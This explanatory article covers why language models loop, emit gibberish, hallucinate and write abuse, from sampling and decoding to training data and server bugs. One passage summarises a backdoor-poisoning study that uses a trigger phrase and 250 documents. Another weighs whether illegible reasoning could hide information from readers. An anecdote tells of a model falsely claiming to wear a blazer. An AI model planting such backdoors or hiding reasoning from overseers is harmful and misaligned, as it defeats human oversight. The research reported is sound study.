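# Why language models produce nonsense, falsehoods and toxic text, and whether they know what they are saying

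## What happens when a language model writes, and what did it learn from?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large models of this kind. To write a reply, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply ends. The output is nearly always fluent, but it can be nonsensical, false or abusive.

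A language model asked for the minutes of a meeting might produce gibberish, repeating "The committee met on Tuesday on Tuesday on Tuesday on" down the page. Asked for help with an essay, it might give a toxic reply such as "You are too stupid to be at a university." I made up those two examples, but *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, describes a real falsehood. A Claude model running a small vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

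These failures have different causes. Loops and garbled strings come mostly from how a program selects from the model's predictions, or from odd entries in the model's vocabulary that rarely came up in training. The blazer claim comes from training that rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Abuse comes from abusive writing in the training data, and from conversations that make such writing a likely continuation.

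### Tokens and the next-token objective

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a useful example because its makers described it unusually fully. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They built the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. The procedure then joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, adds the result to the list, and repeats. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Because the single bytes stay on the list, the model can read and produce any string of text, including nonsense.

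The procedure considers only frequency, so on ordinary text it wasted places in the vocabulary on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" until the researchers forbade merges between letters and punctuation. A string can also be common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model. The result is a glitch token, which the model never properly learned to use. Tokens that the model has learned properly can also cause problems. The essayist Gwern, who experimented at length with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, reports that its arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers had commas in them, because commas change how the digits split into tokens.

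Given the tokens so far, the model has one job, which is to put a probability on every candidate for the next place. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these steps:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where s₁ to sₙ are the tokens and the bar means "given". During training the model runs over real text, and at each place the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters (GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of these numbers) to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

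loss = average over all places of −log p(next token | preceding text)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct token gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss is therefore largest when the model gave a very low probability to what the author wrote next. "Correct" here means only "what stood on the page", so if the page is a joke, a slander or a mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting it.

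Predicting text well requires a model to learn more than how to parrot it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest reliably, a model needs some working version of multiplication. Radford and colleagues found English sentences in their training text that quoted a French phrase and translated it. They conjectured that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks, without anyone labelling the examples, because doing so would improve its predictions.

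One of the tests Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 was LAMBADA, a set of passages with the last word missing, where a human needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess the word. Researchers report results on such tests as perplexity, which converts the loss into a number of options, so a perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The best earlier system scored 99.8 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. GPT-2 still named the right word only about 53% of the time, and Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it.

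### From scores to words

Inside the model, the last step of the calculation yields a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set for each reply. Training usually uses T = 1.

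Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a vocabulary of only three tokens, with invented scores.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Sydney | 1 | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| banana | −1 | 3.5% | 12.2% |

At T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the top candidate's probability is 7.39 / 10.48, or 70.5%. At T = 2, halving each score before taking the exponential narrows the gaps between the candidates, and the weakest candidate's probability rises the most. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text it uses to predict the next token.

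Absurd choices like "banana" lead to gibberish. If each step of a twenty-token sentence carried the same risk of an absurd choice, the chance of at least one would be about 51% at the lower temperature and 93% at the higher. A real model gives any single absurd token a probability far below 3.5%, but there are tens of thousands of such tokens, and their small probabilities add up.

"Sydney" is a different problem because it is false but is the kind of thing people write. At T = 1, about one answer in four would contain it, and nothing in the procedure marks that answer as worse than the others. Lowering the temperature helps here only because the true answer happens to have the top score. If the scores of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, a temperature near zero would produce "Sydney" almost every time, in the same tone. Once "Sydney" is on the page, the most likely next words are the ones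 that fit it, perhaps a clause about the parliament buildings on the harbour.

### Two stages of training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which does not necessarily answer questions. After "What is the capital of Australia?" it may well produce "What is the capital of Austria?", because quiz questions often come in lists.

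Users of base models therefore learned to write text whose natural continuation was what they wanted. Gwern's examples for GPT-3 include a passage preceded by "My second grader asked me what this passage means", which makes a simple summary a likely continuation. Marks and colleagues describe an early way of making an assistant, in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and the model continued the pattern. Gwern concluded that a poor prompt or bad sampling settings can make a model fail at a task it can do. This warning is relevant to the tests that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis ran on GPT-3, but it also gives enthusiasts an excuse for almost any failure.

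Post-training is the later stage that turns a text predictor into a model that acts as an assistant by default. Developers give the model example answers to imitate. They also have people rate its replies, and they use automatic rewards where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rated replies more probable. Marks and colleagues summarise this as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and making inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. They argue that the process selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can imitate.

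A language model first learns to write plausible text, and this is the longest stage of its training. Training can also make its answers true in two ways. The first is through the data. Most pages that mention Australia's capital name Canberra, so the likely answer is also the true one. The second is post-training, which works as far as the raters and checking programs can tell true replies from false ones. A rater who can't check a claim can only reward the way it reads. The data and post-training also affect whether the model writes abuse. A model trained on very little abuse will seldom give it a high probability, while one trained on plenty depends on post-training to make it improbable in conversations with users. Neither may help with an obscure question, such as a minor official's date of birth. Few pages give the date and hardly any rater would know it, but the model learns what a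 date of birth looks like from every page of the relevant type.

### The web, and Reddit in particular

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI have publicly described the text GPT-2 learned from. They wanted text on as many subjects as possible, and the obvious source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They rejected it because many of its documents were mostly unintelligible, a problem that earlier researchers had reported and that they saw in their own first experiments.

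Instead, they let Reddit users do the sorting. Reddit is a discussion site where people post links and comments and vote them up or down, and a post's "karma" is the balance of those votes. The team collected every outbound link with at least 3 karma, which came to 45 million links, none from after December 2017. After removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, or about 5,000 characters a document. They called the collection WebText. They removed all Wikipedia pages because many of their planned tests drew on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

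Three karma is a low bar, which Radford and colleagues treat as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Requiring it is a sensible way to keep out machine-made junk, which makes the model less likely to produce gibberish. It does much less to keep out falsehoods, since a false story can be very interesting, and it offers no obvious protection against abusive text. OpenAI later used WebText, along with other curated collections, as examples of good text for the classifier that selected Common Crawl pages for GPT-3.

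GPT-2 was trained on WebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to, such as news stories, blogs and manuals. People often say that it "learned from Reddit", which is only loosely right. Reddit users' taste shaped the selection of pages, but a model learns the tone and slang of arguments in Reddit's comments by training on the posts themselves.

Reddit now sells access to its users' posts as training data. In February 2024 Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* announced access to Reddit's Data API, a direct feed of the site's content, so that Google could "display, train on, and otherwise use" it. According to the announcement, the deal did not change Google's existing use of public web pages, which includes training. The price was $60 million a year, according to a Reuters report cited by 404 Media. In the filing for its stock-market launch, Reddit valued its data-licensing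 contracts at $203 million or more over two to three years. OpenAI made its own deal with Reddit in May 2024. The companies' joint statement (OpenAI, 2024) describes bringing Reddit content into ChatGPT in real time and does not mention training, but Fortune (2024) reported that the deal also permits training.

The two uses in that deal, retrieval and training, are easy to confuse. When a chatbot retrieves a Reddit thread at answer time, the software fetches the thread and places it in the text that the model continues. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the thread's influence ends with the conversation. A post in the training data shifts the parameters very slightly, as do billions of other passages, and it can influence replies even when Reddit never comes up. A joke posted this morning can appear as fact in an answer this afternoon through retrieval, but not through training,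 which takes far longer. Deleting the post prevents the chatbot from retrieving it later but doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

From about 25 June 2024, Reddit instructed all web crawlers, apparently except Google's, to stay off its whole site (Willison, 2024). It has sued Anthropic over unauthorised use of its content, and has also sued the search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms. In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit's executives were discussing whether to renew the agreement with Google. Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Drops As Soft Q4 Revenue Guidance, Search Traffic Decline* reported that both licences were still in force at the end of October, and that Reddit was planning to show its pages only to people who log in, partly to protect its data.

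It is hard to say how much any of this shapes a current model. In Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, claims that language models "would not exist as we know them" without his site and that it is among the largest single sources of their training data, but he is selling that data. Reddit's contracts allow Google and OpenAI to train on its posts, but they don't show how many posts went into which model, which forums the developers left out, or how much weight the rest received against books, code and other web pages. OpenAI withheld how it had put together GPT-4's training data from its 2023 technical report on the model, and the large commercial developers have not returned to publishing descriptions as full as the one for WebText. When a current assistant insults somebody, an outsider cannot tell whether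 the pattern came from a Reddit thread, another forum or the dialogue in a novel.

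## Why does a fluent model sometimes loop or produce gibberish?

The cause of gibberish is usually easier to find than the cause of an insult. Anyone can download an open model and make it produce nonsense instead of sensible prose by changing one setting. When a company's chatbot breaks down for thousands of users at once, its engineers can look for the change that caused it.

### The likeliest text is not good text

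Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into tokens. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most likely token every time, which can make the model loop.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues compared decoding rules on a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters. They gave it openings of web pages it had not trained on, generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens under each rule, and compared them with what people had written. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. They also measured the perplexity of each set of texts, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each next word.

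| How the words were chosen | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| By human authors | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| The same, at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Searching for very probable text can make a model loop, even when the search looks more than one token ahead. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, looped in nearly three quarters of passages. Because it considers only the next token, it can miss the most probable sentence. Beam search partly corrects this by keeping several candidate continuations and comparing their total probabilities. With 16 candidates, it found text even more probable than the greedy text, but 29% of its passages still looped.

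If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that would happen only about once in three thousand trillion tries. Real sequences almost always include tails, just as real writing includes words a reader would not have guessed. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is built into language, because people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, a better model of the same kind would still write badly if it always chose the most likely word.

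Sampling from the whole vocabulary causes the opposite problem. Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 produced a "Professor Chuperas Omwell" and the quotation "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues blame what they call the unreliable tail, the many thousands of improbable tokens like "banana". Suppose that the tail gives every step a 1% chance of a bad choice, independently of the others. The chance of at least one bad choice in 200 tokens is then

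1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. Cutting the risk to 0.05% per token brings this down to about 10%, but over the 10,000 tokens that a reasoning model might write, the same small risk adds up to more than 99%. A bad token also influences everything written after it, so one invented word can lead to a paragraph about the thing it names.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, cuts off the tail. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it in the same paper. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. It then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from this set, called the nucleus. In the earlier example, Canberra had 70.5%, Sydney 25.9% and banana 3.5%. With p = 0.95, the program keeps only Canberra and Sydney, which add up to 96.4%. Rescaling raises Canberra to 73.1% and Sydney to 26.9%,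 so the method removes the gibberish but makes the false answer slightly more likely.

The older top-k rule keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as 40, which is too many after "The capital of Australia is" and probably too few after "She walked into the room and saw a". The nucleus grows and shrinks with the model's uncertainty, which is why text sampled from it came close to human text on both measures in the table. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason for such cut-offs. It proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of following in real language.

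### How a loop feeds itself

Greedy decoding can explain why a model repeats a sentence once, but not why the repetition goes on for pages. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated sentences such as "I love oranges" up to 100 times and recorded the probability that a model gave to each word in each copy. After a single repetition, over 90% of the words were more probable than in the first copy. The probabilities kept rising with each further copy until they levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were likely from the start, which is the kind greedy decoding produces.

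The effect appeared even when the sentence was a string of random words, so it doesn't depend on the content. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut of finding the last place where the same words occurred and copying what came next. Copying often improves prediction, because a name that appears once in an article will probably appear again.

Researchers still disagree about where the shortcut comes from. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that it comes from the training data. They sorted five collections of text by how repetitive the passages were, split each collection into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. When the researchers randomly hid repeated phrases from the model during training,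 loops became much rarer. The other account attributes the shortcut to the trained network, particularly to circuits that copy earlier text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that when a loop sets in during a long text, some of the network's attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, concentrate on a narrow stretch of recent text. The two accounts are compatible, since repetitive data could produce the copying circuits. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the causal experiments each used a few models trained with a single recipe, and that nobody had compared a wide range of independently trained models on one measure.

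Larger models loop less, but increasing size alone is an inefficient way to reduce looping. Li and colleagues found that repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but only slightly beyond that, and a model with 66 billion was still very repetitive under greedy decoding. The effect of post-training depended on how repetitive its examples were. In the output of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 48% of two-word sequences were repeats. Training it on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition lowered the figure to 15%, while training it on instructions made from more repetitive Wikipedia text raised it to 54%.

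### Getting into a loop and getting out

A long loop requires two things to go wrong. The model has to start repeating, and then it has to keep going at every step. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, express this as an upper limit:

chance of a long loop ≤ R × ρᵐ

R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of staying in it at any one step, and m is the number of steps needed for the text to count as degenerate. Because ρ is raised to the power m, small changes in ρ have a large effect. A 99% chance of staying at each step gives a 37% chance of staying for 100 steps, while a 95% chance gives about 0.6%.

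To test how easily a loop can be disrupted at its start, the researchers generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, found where each loop began, and replaced the first two tokens there with others that the model had also rated highly. The share of looping texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. This method can't yet prevent loops as a model writes, because the researchers had to see the finished loop to know where it started. They also found that pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it takes less computing power to run, raised the share under nucleus sampling from 5.9% to between 12% and 15%, even after further training to repair the damage. People who run a pruned model on their own computer may therefore see loops more often than users of the full model.

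Nucleus sampling can make a loop harder to leave. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that if p is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of at least 90%, the method cuts off every other token. If this happens at every position, the loop can't end until the program reaches its length limit. In tests on eleven open models, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were trapped in this way for their last ten repetitions. None were trapped when the program sampled from the full vocabulary, although the chance of leaving the loop could be tiny. At a low temperature, the model can be less certain of the next token and still get trapped. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before it cuts off the tail, an original probability of about 82% is enough.

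Penalising words that have already appeared is an obvious way to prevent loops, but it also penalises words the text needs to reuse. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty changed a stock refusal in Google's Gemma 4 models from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus", because "that" had already been used.

A more selective method is DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", which several popular programs for running open models now include. It leaves a token alone unless choosing it would extend an exact copy of an earlier passage. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, give the amount it subtracts from the token's score as

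penalty = λ × βⁿ⁻ᴸ

where n is the length of the copied stretch so far and L is the length it allows. With the common settings λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2, a three-token match costs 1.4 points, which divides the token's odds against an unpenalised rival by about 4. A five-token match costs 4.29 points and divides them by about 73. In tests on three small models, DRY cut the rate at which the text continued an earlier passage word for word by 47%. Random changes to the scores, made equally often, had no clear effect.

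DRY stops counting a match at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, to avoid penalising correctly formatted lists. Chen and Wang found that it can therefore miss loops in lists and tables of short entries, where no stretch between two such marks is long enough to trigger a large penalty. All 199 loops that survived DRY in their tests were of this sort. They also report that DRY lowered scores on two maths tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points in models with at most 9 billion parameters, whereas Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss in school-level maths on a model with 70 billion. Each team was evaluating its own method. The difference in model size might explain the conflicting results, though a worked solution has to copy its own equations exactly, and DRY penalises such repetition.

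Loops also cost money, because a looping model never produces the token that ends a reply. It runs until it hits the length limit, occupying memory that other users' requests need. In *DharmaOCR*, a paper on models that transcribe scanned pages, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that one looping request can nearly double the computing time for a whole set of requests. Training their models to prefer good transcriptions to looping ones cut the rate of loops by up to 88%. Another transcription model, *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), received zero reward during training for any output that ended in a repeated fragment.

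This kind of training may be one reason users of commercial chatbots seldom see loops. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), two open Qwen models that corrected transcriptions looped in 3.37% and 1.42% of their outputs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models also differed in size and in how the researchers ran them, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

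### Loops in reasoning models

Loops have returned in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a version with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%.

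Another small model, OpenThinker3, learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning. It looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A perfect imitation would have looped no more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues infer that the student learned the teacher's reasoning badly. To illustrate the mechanism they propose, suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and the student cannot distinguish it from four others. Training then spreads the 70% evenly over the five candidates, giving each 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most likely step, and greedy decoding picks it again and again.

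In one transcript, the small model correctly counted the possible pairings of twelve letters, made little further progress, and ended up repeating "the word is the pair sorted". When the researchers gave the same unfinished text to the teacher, it made substantial progress. The small model also looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13%). Raising the temperature broke most of the loops, but the small models' solutions remained much longer than the teacher's, because randomness doesn't supply the step they are missing.

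### Tokens the model never learned

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that some GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", one model output "distribute". Other such strings led to evasions, unrelated words or insults.

SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a Reddit user who posted in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. The most active members posted so often that their names were among the most frequent strings in the text OpenAI used to build its vocabulary, so several of the names became single tokens. The most likely explanation for why these names became glitch tokens is that the text used to train the models left out most of those threads.

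A network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which starts out random. Training shapes the embedding through the passages in which the token occurs. If the token never occurs, the numbers stay close to meaningless, and the rest of the network receives an input unlike any it was trained on. A person can copy an unfamiliar username letter by letter, but a model that receives the whole name as one token has no direct access to its spelling.

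Sander Land and Max Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search for such tokens into a routine check. They first set aside vocabulary entries that no ordinary text could produce. They then ranked the remaining tokens by their embeddings, since untrained tokens tend to have unusually small embeddings or ones that resemble those of entries known to be unused. Finally, they prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it almost no probability. In most of the models they tested, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Developers can avoid most of the problem by building the vocabulary from the same text they train the model on.

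### Faults in the servers

On 20 February 2024, users began posting ChatGPT replies that drifted into nonsense, some of it half in Spanish. According to OpenAI's incident report, an update intended to improve the service had introduced a bug into the step that selects tokens. Each token is represented by a number, and the system was picking slightly wrong numbers. This happened because the inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics processors, gave incorrect results on some hardware configurations. OpenAI fixed the fault within a day.

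Anthropic described a subtler case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Through August and early September of that year, users complained that Claude had got worse, and engineers found three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another, a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of an English answer.

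The third bug affected the search for the most likely tokens. The servers used an approximate method to save time, but a hidden fault in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made that method return the wrong candidates. Parts of the calculation also ran at different numerical precisions and could rank different tokens highest. When that happened, the most likely token could be dropped from the list. Anthropic's usual tests missed much of this, partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated wrong token and finished the task.

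Serving software can also produce loops. In *Gemma-3-1b-it having trouble with long promts, unlike VLLM*, a post on the forum of the software company Modular, a user describes running the same small Gemma model in two programs. Given a very long prompt, the model answered properly in one program and wrote "The. The. The. The." in the other. This is a single user's report, but since only the software differed, it suggests that the software caused the loop.

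### Bad text in the training data

Someone can also deliberately train a model to produce gibberish. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute did so in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Each poisoned document began like an ordinary web page, continued with a trigger phrase (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended with several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed these documents into the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

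One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then wrote gibberish. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The experiment suggests that a fixed number of documents is enough, and almost anyone could put 250 pages on the web. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The experiment leaves open whether a fixed number is enough for much larger models, or for behaviour more complicated than random text.

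The gibberish here is a correct prediction. In training, random tokens always followed the trigger, so the model minimizes its loss by spreading its probability over the whole vocabulary whenever the trigger appears.

Training models on text that other models wrote can cause slower damage. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

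The researchers call this model collapse, and it starts when rare things disappear from the data. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 entries in a dataset, and a model that only counts frequencies generates 1,000 new entries. The phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing among them. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never comes back. As more phrases are lost this way, the text becomes less varied with each round. Language models lose rare phrases less easily than simple counting models do, but they also estimate rare events from few examples.

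The experiment discards the human text after the first round, and critics object that nobody trains models this way. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, and the errors stopped growing. But in the mathematical model in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), even a very small fixed share of synthetic text can stop a learner from improving as its dataset grows. The web does accumulate text as Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume, and developers filter what they collect, so a collapse into gibberish is unlikely, but a gradual loss of unusual phrases and facts would be much harder to notice.

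### Reasoning that becomes illegible

Some reasoning models write chains of thought that people can't follow but still give a clear answer. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a model trained by rewarding correct final answers, mixed languages and was hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model in which words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" kept appearing with no clear meaning in ordinary English.

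This differs from a loop because the text keeps changing and the model often gets the answer right. A possible cause is that training rewards correct answers whether or not the steps in between are readable, so nothing stops the wording from drifting.

What the strange text does is less clear. It might be a working shorthand, in which words have taken on new uses that help the model reach its answer. It might be a leftover, if training reinforced whatever tokens happened to occur in successful attempts, including useless ones. A third suggestion is that the model is hiding information in text that looks like noise. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found illegible passages in most of them, with Claude models as the exception. When he made a model answer from the legible parts alone, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests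 that the rest was doing some work. But when he sampled many responses to the same question, the more legible ones were neither more nor less accurate. Cutting pieces out of a chain of thought also gives the model an unusual text to continue, and that could account for some of the drop. The evidence rules out the idea that all illegible text is idle, but it doesn't show that the text is a code. (Whether readable reasoning is a true account of how a model reached its answer is a separate question.)

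### Which failures bear on understanding

A server fault has no bearing on whether a model understands anything, because the model's parameters, and therefore its abilities, are the same before and after the repair. The same is true of a badly chosen temperature or cut-off. Anyone who cites gibberish as evidence against a model first has to show that the software was working and the settings were reasonable.

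Loops are weaker evidence that a model doesn't understand its text than they seem, because the model's task is to predict what comes next on the page. A person who understood a sentence would see no point in writing it forty times, but if shown a page that already repeated it forty times, they would also bet on a forty-first. This prediction is sensible, but using it to write text produces a loop. Loops in mathematical reasoning are better evidence, because the model repeats itself where it has failed to learn the next step and a stronger model can supply it. Even these loops only show a gap in one model's grasp of one kind of problem.

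Glitch tokens show that a model's ability to use a word comes entirely from the training passages that contain it. If there were none, the model may be unable even to copy the word. People who argue that a system trained on text alone cannot mean anything by its words start from a similar observation, but they apply it to every word in the vocabulary.

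## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

A false date of birth looks just like a true one, so it is harder to notice than the obviously odd output of a glitch token. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer was "Production Guild of Great Britain", though "I don't know" would also have been acceptable.

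Researchers call such plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations. The PGGB example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026, DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w). The four researchers, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training data were true. They think later training fails to remove these falsehoods because the usual tests reward guessing.

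### Recognising a true statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with deciding whether a given statement is true, which looks easier. Their imagined test, called Is-It-Valid, divides all the plausible texts on a subject into valid texts and errors, counting "I don't know" as valid. A coin toss decides whether the test-taker sees a valid text, drawn according to how often it occurs in the training data, or an error chosen at random. The test-taker then has to decide which it is.

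Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to accept a text when its probability is above 1/E and to reject it otherwise. With V for the number of valid texts, the theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of verdicts in the test that are wrong. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the training data those texts make up.

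The factor of 2 is needed because the test halves the weight of every text in it. An error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E of appearing in the model's own writing, but only 1/(2E) of appearing in the test. Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training data, and so gives wrong verdicts on 15% of the test. If δ is close to zero, the model also writes rejected texts about 30% of the time. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones can make up at most V/E of the model's output, and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

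Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training data, and ignore the option of abstaining. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below 1/364, so it rejects all of them, including the right one. That verdict is wrong in half of the test. δ is zero, because the model accepts nothing, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least

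2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%

The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

The bound is weak if δ is large, so the argument depends on pretraining making δ small. It should, because if a model gave its accepted texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss, and pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its loss. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict human writing very badly, because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. Its δ would be large, and pretraining would push it away from that behaviour.

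### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the facts that a training set leaves out, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions with arbitrary answers, such as birthdays. They call the share of training examples whose fact appears only once the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

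error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections are small only when the dataset is large. With a billion examples, they lower the 20% to about 18.9%, before subtracting δ. With a million, they lower it to under 8%.

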